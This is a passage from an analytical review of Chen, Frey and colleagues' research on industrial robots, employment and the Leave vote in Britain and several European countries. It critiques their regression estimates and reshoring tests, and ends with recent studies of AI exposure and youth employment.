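This is possible, but the investment figures don't show where anyone was hiring. The American study compared places too, so it would also have missed gains that spread across the country. The explanation works only if the gains were more scattered in Britain than in the United States. The authors also mention that both countries have weak unions and little collective bargaining, which could produce similar results whatever the number of robots.

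A test within Britain gives the model little support. If the model is right, robots should have eliminated more jobs in places that already had many robots in 1993. Chen and colleagues tried five ways of dividing places into those with high and low initial exposure. None of the five differences is statistically significant, and two have the wrong sign. They call the evidence "mixed", which overstates its support for the model.

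### Robots, imports and the Leave vote

Chen and colleagues test whether robots or Chinese imports increased support for leaving the European Union in the 2016 referendum. They compare the Leave share in 347 areas with each area's exposure to robots and Chinese imports between 1993 and 2015. One more robot per thousand workers is associated with a Leave share 0.05 percentage points lower, and $1,000 more in imports per worker with a share 0.03 points higher. Neither association is close to statistically significant.

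The estimate for robots is reasonably precise, so it is fairly good evidence of a small effect. The top of its 95 percent range is a gain for Leave of 0.37 points for each extra robot per thousand workers. In most areas, exposure rose by less than 0.5 robots per thousand workers up to 2007, so even the top of the range would have added less than 0.2 points to the Leave vote there, and Leave won nationally with 51.9 percent.

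Colantone and Stanig, in *Global competition and Brexit* (2018), found that areas more exposed to Chinese imports voted more heavily for Leave. When Chen and colleagues use the same specification, they get a similar result, with a significant rise of 0.175 points in the Leave vote per $1,000 of imports. The estimate falls to 0.03 in their own specification, which compares areas within smaller regions and controls for more local characteristics, including education, ethnic mix and the types of jobs people did in 1991.

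Their version better accounts for the possibility that import-exposed places would have voted Leave anyway. But if voters reacted to the decline of their whole region, and not just of their own district, comparing neighbouring districts within small regions would remove much of the effect.

The authors had to reconcile this with the American election paper, in which Chen, Berger and Frey linked robots to the swing to Trump. They say the British result is unsurprising because Britain has so few robots and Chinese imports. They calculate that the 6,482 robots Britain added between 1993 and 2015 eliminated 58,338 jobs. That figure assumes nine jobs lost per robot, the estimate for the period up to 2007. Their own estimate for 1993 to 2015 is half as large, which would put the total at about 29,000.

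Britain's small number of robots can explain why they didn't decide the referendum, but not why the estimated effect of each additional robot is close to zero, because the regression already compares places with more robots to places with fewer. The American estimates were 1.309 points per robot in the preferred version and 0.545 in the simpler one, both above the top of the British range. The units differ slightly because the British figure refers to robots in the five European countries, but that alone is unlikely to explain why the preferred American estimate is so much higher.

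Job losses may have to reach a certain level before they affect how people vote, or British voters who lost out to machines may not have seen leaving the EU as an answer. The damage may also have come earlier. Chen and colleagues cite research by Becker, Fetzer and Novy that links the Leave vote to low incomes, unemployment and a historical dependence on manufacturing. Britain had been losing factory jobs long before 1993, and a regression on robots and imports since then would miss any resentment from those earlier losses.

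## Robots in eight European countries, and what the papers say about AI: 2021 to 2026

A year before their British paper with Presidente, Chen and Frey compared robots and jobs in Britain, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Norway, Spain and Sweden. They wrote this study, *Automation and Adjustment in Europe* (2021), for the EU's Technequality project. They then turned it into the journal article *Robots and reshoring* (2024), in which they drop France and try to explain why robots seem to have eliminated more jobs in some countries than in others.

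### One method, nine sets of data

The method is again the shift-share comparison, but the robot measure allows for growth in output. An industry that sells more will buy more of everything, including robots, so Chen and Frey subtract the robots it would have added just to keep pace:

adjusted rise = (robots at the end − robots at the start) / workers − (robots at the start / workers) × growth in output

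The authors count robots per thousand workers, using the number of workers in 1990. If an industry goes from 10 robots per thousand workers to 15 while its output grows by 20 percent, two of the five new robots only match its growth, and the adjusted rise is 3. For their instrument, the authors average the adjusted rise across other European countries and combine it with job shares from the previous decade. They leave Germany out of the average because it was so far ahead.

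The national regressions look alike but use quite different data. The areas range from 22 large French regions to 402 German districts. Most of the periods end in 2006 or 2007, before the financial crisis, but the Italian and Spanish figures run from 1991 to 2011. Chen and Frey scale these changes down to fit the shorter period, but that doesn't remove the effects of the crisis, which hit Spain's construction industry especially hard.

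France had only 19 usable regions, and its instruments were very weak (a test statistic of 1.85, far below the usual minimum of 10). This is probably why it is missing from the 2024 article.

In the 2021 report, the checks are also weakest for Norway, which has the largest estimate. Norwegian data on local industries don't go back before 1990, so Chen and Frey had to use job shares from 1995. They also couldn't test whether the exposed places were already following a different trend.

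They could run that test for Germany, where employment grew significantly faster between 1985 and 1995 in the areas with more exposure to robots. Chen and Frey nevertheless write that they found no significant earlier trends. The earlier growth casts some doubt on the German estimate, but controlling for it barely changes the estimate.

### Losses in Italy, Norway and Britain

Each figure in the table is a 2024 estimate of the change in the employment-to-population ratio, in percentage points, for one more robot per thousand workers, after allowing for Chinese imports. Standard errors are in brackets.

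| Country | All jobs | Manufacturing | Other jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | -1.932 (0.681) | -0.506 (0.302) | -1.391 (0.607) |
| Italy | -0.545 (0.152) | -0.320 (0.085) | -0.225 (0.141) |
| Britain | -0.385 (0.186) | -0.238 (0.080) | -0.144 (0.186) |
| Sweden | -0.300 (0.198) | -0.233 (0.178) | -0.075 (0.119) |
| Finland | -0.236 (0.741) | -0.592 (0.701) | 0.446 (0.366) |
| Germany | -0.102 (0.066) | -0.060 (0.051) | -0.043 (0.032) |
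| Spain | 0.072 (0.118) | -0.206 (0.076) | 0.279 (0.131) |
| Denmark | 0.525 (0.750) | -0.097 (0.523) | 0.625 (0.762) |

Only Norway, Italy and Britain have a statistically significant loss of total employment, but the estimates that are not significant vary widely in precision. The German estimate is precise, with a 95 percent range from -0.23 to 0.03, so any effect per robot was small, though Germany added far more robots than Britain. The Danish range runs from a loss of 0.9 points to a gain of 2.0, which includes the Italian estimate, so Denmark may have done no better than Italy.

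Manufacturing estimates are negative in all eight countries, and significant at the 5 percent level in Italy, Spain and Britain. In the 2024 article, Chen and Frey conclude that gains in other sectors seemingly offset the losses in the countries with no significant overall effect. The evidence for this is good only in Spain. Denmark and Finland also have positive estimates outside manufacturing, but these are too imprecise to show much. In Germany and Sweden the estimates outside manufacturing are slightly negative, so there is no sign of an offset.

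The Finnish result also depends on the car industry. When Chen and Frey leave car making out of the robot measure, one more robot per thousand workers lowers the Finnish ratio by 2.79 points, with a standard error of 0.78. This estimate is hard to reconcile with the conclusion that robots had no significant effect in Finland.

Norway is the strangest case. Nearly three-quarters of its loss was outside manufacturing, and it was a loss only relative to other parts of Norway. The employment ratio rose sharply even in the quarter of areas most exposed to robots, by 10.5 points, compared with 12.8 points in the least exposed quarter. If something else helped the less industrial areas grow faster and the controls didn't account for it, the regression would count its effect as an effect of robots.

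The estimates for Norway and Britain were much larger in 2021, at 3.22 and 0.94 points. A change of units probably explains part of the drop. The 2021 figures refer to robots in the country itself, while the 2024 figures, like those in the British paper, refer to robots in other European countries. Norway and Britain used few robots, so an extra robot abroad corresponded to only a fraction of one at home. Italy used many more, and its estimate rose from 0.42 to 0.55.

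Other economists have found different results for the same countries. Wolfgang Dauth and colleagues found that new service jobs made up for those lost in German manufacturing between 1994 and 2014, and Davide Dottori found no harm to total employment in Italy up to 2016. Chen and Frey point out that both studies cover later years, when robots may have raised productivity more. Dottori's estimates for the years up to 2001 are close to Chen and Frey's.

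### Which workers lost most

Chen and Frey concluded in 2021 that men and young workers bore most of the losses. Their estimates point that way but are mostly too imprecise to establish it. The estimate for men is negative in all nine countries but significant only in Italy, at the 10 percent level. The estimate for workers aged 24 or under is significantly negative only in Germany. In Italy, where the youngest group includes people up to 29, robots were associated with more jobs for the young and fewer for those aged 30 to 54.

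The evidence on skills is somewhat better. Unskilled workers lost jobs in Germany and Britain, and both results are significant at the 1 percent level. Chen and Frey found no general rise in demand for skilled workers, which distinguishes robots from earlier computer technology. Spain did gain skilled jobs, apparently outside manufacturing. The countries still aren't fully comparable, because the authors define skill by education in most of them and by occupation in Britain.

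### Few robots, large losses

In 2021 Chen and Frey thought that Norway and Britain lost so many jobs per robot because they had few robots. They cited research by Georg Graetz and Guy Michaels on diminishing returns, in which each additional robot raises productivity less as the number of robots grows.

But under the task model in the later British paper, a country with few robots should lose fewer jobs per robot, because the first robots raise productivity most. Chen and Frey partly acknowledged this problem in 2021 and replied that local comparisons miss gains that spread across the country. That doesn't explain why the measured losses are larger in countries with few robots.

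Differences in how much exposure rose may be a simpler explanation. In the 2021 data, exposure rose by about 2.2 robots per thousand workers in the average Italian area, but by only about 0.3 in the average Norwegian or British one. Multiplying these increases by the 2021 estimates gives a loss of about 0.9 points in Italy, 1.0 in Norway and 0.3 in Britain. The Norwegian loss per robot is almost eight times the Italian one, but the loss in an average area is about the same in both countries.

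One would expect this if industrial places were falling behind partly for reasons unrelated to robots. The regression would divide that decline by the number of robots, so fewer robots would mean a larger estimated harm per robot.

Labour institutions don't easily explain the differences between countries either. Dauth and colleagues suggested that strong unions helped protect German workers, but Norway also has strong unions. Chen and Frey note that the Nordic countries fared differently despite having similar institutions. The gap between Norway and Sweden in the table would be unlikely to arise by chance alone.

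### Bringing production back

In the 2024 article, Chen and Frey explore two other explanations and report "some support" for both. Some places may have invested more in technologies that create jobs alongside robots. Robots may also have led to reshoring, where firms bring production back from abroad because machines have made it cheap enough to do at home.

Chen and Frey test for reshoring by checking whether robots eliminated fewer factory jobs in areas where Chinese imports grew more, as would be expected if robots let firms make things they had been buying from China. They multiply each area's exposure to robots by its exposure to Chinese imports and add the product to the regression. A positive coefficient is consistent with reshoring.

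The coefficient is positive and significant in Finland (0.087, standard error 0.032) and Norway (0.824, standard error 0.363). In Germany it is significant only at the 10 percent level, and in the other five countries there is no clear effect.

Chen and Frey also ran a version with Chinese imports of intermediate goods, the parts and materials that firms use to make other products. These imports are a better indicator of offshoring than imports of finished goods such as toys. The result is significant only for Germany, where one more unit of exposure to these imports cuts the estimated loss of factory jobs per robot from 0.21 points to 0.09.

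"Some support" is a fair description of these results. The significant ones all have the expected sign, but Finland and Norway pass only the first test. A positive coefficient could also have another cause. If Chinese competition had already closed a factory, robots couldn't eliminate its jobs, so they would appear to do less damage in places with more imports even if no production came back. Reshoring also can't explain why Norway did worst, since Norway has one of the clearer signs of it.

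Later research makes the link between robots and reshoring more believable, though not the link to jobs. *Global value chains in a world of uncertainty and automation* (Faber, Kilic and colleagues, 2025) studied 18 rich countries between 2000 and 2014. When political or economic uncertainty rose in the developing countries that supplied an industry, the industry shifted towards domestic inputs, but only if robots could do much of its work. In those industries, a one-standard-deviation rise in uncertainty cut purchases from developing countries by about 10 percent.

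However, Faber and colleagues found no matching rise in purchases from domestic suppliers. They think firms may have brought the work inside their own factories. If robots did that work, few jobs would have come back. In *The role of Industry 4.0 in global value chains across Europe*, Lamperti, Lavoratori and Tredicine also found that industrial robots were correlated with reshoring, notably from Asia, but this doesn't show which caused the other.

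Evidence on complementary technology fits less well with Chen and Frey's findings. In *Robots, ICT and employment*, Bosone, Gambacorta and colleagues (2026) compared industries in 20 European countries from 1995 to 2020, looking at robots together with investment in information and communication technology (ICT).

In industries that had no robots in 1995, adding robots went with faster job growth, especially where ICT investment was high. In industries that already had robots, a one-standard-deviation rise in robot use went with annual job growth 0.8 percentage points faster where ICT investment was low, but 0.4 points slower where it was high. So ICT investment seems to help robots create jobs early on and replace workers later.

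This also fits the task model better than the 2021 explanation, because industries new to robots did well. But Bosone and colleagues compare industries rather than places. Their less favourable result comes from a small group, because fewer than a quarter of their 301 observations had any robots in 1995.

Results vary so much that applying one country's figure to another would be unwise. *Robots and Jobs*, Acemoglu and Restrepo's American study, put the loss at 0.18 to 0.34 points per robot. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) warns against applying those numbers to other countries or to future humanoid robots. The same review cites research by Adachi, Kawaguchi and Saito, which found that cheaper robots increased employment because the industries that bought them expanded.

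### What the papers say about AI

Chen and Frey treat AI mainly as something their robot counts leave out, and in 2021 they called this omission the main limitation of the data. The joint papers also suggest that software and AI could make the effects on jobs larger, and the election paper ended with a warning about AI. None of the papers measures AI use. Chen and Frey's May 2021 slides on the Technequality results don't mention AI. All these remarks are joint, so they don't show what Chen alone thinks about AI.

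Counting software might not make the estimated losses larger. If firms that bought robots also bought software, some of the jobs attributed to robots in the regressions were lost to software, and counting both would split the same loss between them. AI could also affect different people than robots do, since it can do office work that industrial robots can't.

Mammadov (2026), in *Automation and Jobs*, did include AI, using data on 18 industries in 32 European countries from 1994 to 2019. More robots were associated with fewer routine jobs, but the losses were smaller in industries more exposed to AI. This seems to contradict the suggestion that AI will make things worse.

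It is weak evidence about today's AI, though. The data end three years before ChatGPT's release. Mammadov also treats exposure to AI as a fixed trait of each industry, so the result may mean only that robots did less harm in knowledge-intensive industries. And the study's model assumes that AI makes workers more productive instead of replacing them.

### Young workers since ChatGPT

More recent studies cover the years in which generative AI spread, and their findings on young workers differ. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...*, found that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the most AI-exposed jobs was 19 percent below that of their peers. The Chen in this Stanford study is the economist Ruyu Chen, not Chinchih Chen.

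The Banque de France (2026) reported in *Generative AI* that permanent hiring of young people in France had fallen more in occupations exposed to AI since late 2022, but found no discernible fall in total headcount. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring, according to a November 2026 article by Head Topics, *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline*. Youth hiring in Canada also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI, which suggests a weak job market was at least partly responsible.

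Chen and Frey measure exposure to robots by taking the number of machines that firms installed and spreading it over places. Studies of AI exposure usually start from occupations and estimate how much of the work AI could do or help with, so a translator counts as highly exposed even if the employer has never bought an AI system. AI also has no natural unit to count, because one subscription may be used to draft a few emails a week and another to do most of someone's job. So AI has no equivalent of "one more robot per thousand workers", and the 19 percent gap can't be put on the same scale as the European robot estimates.
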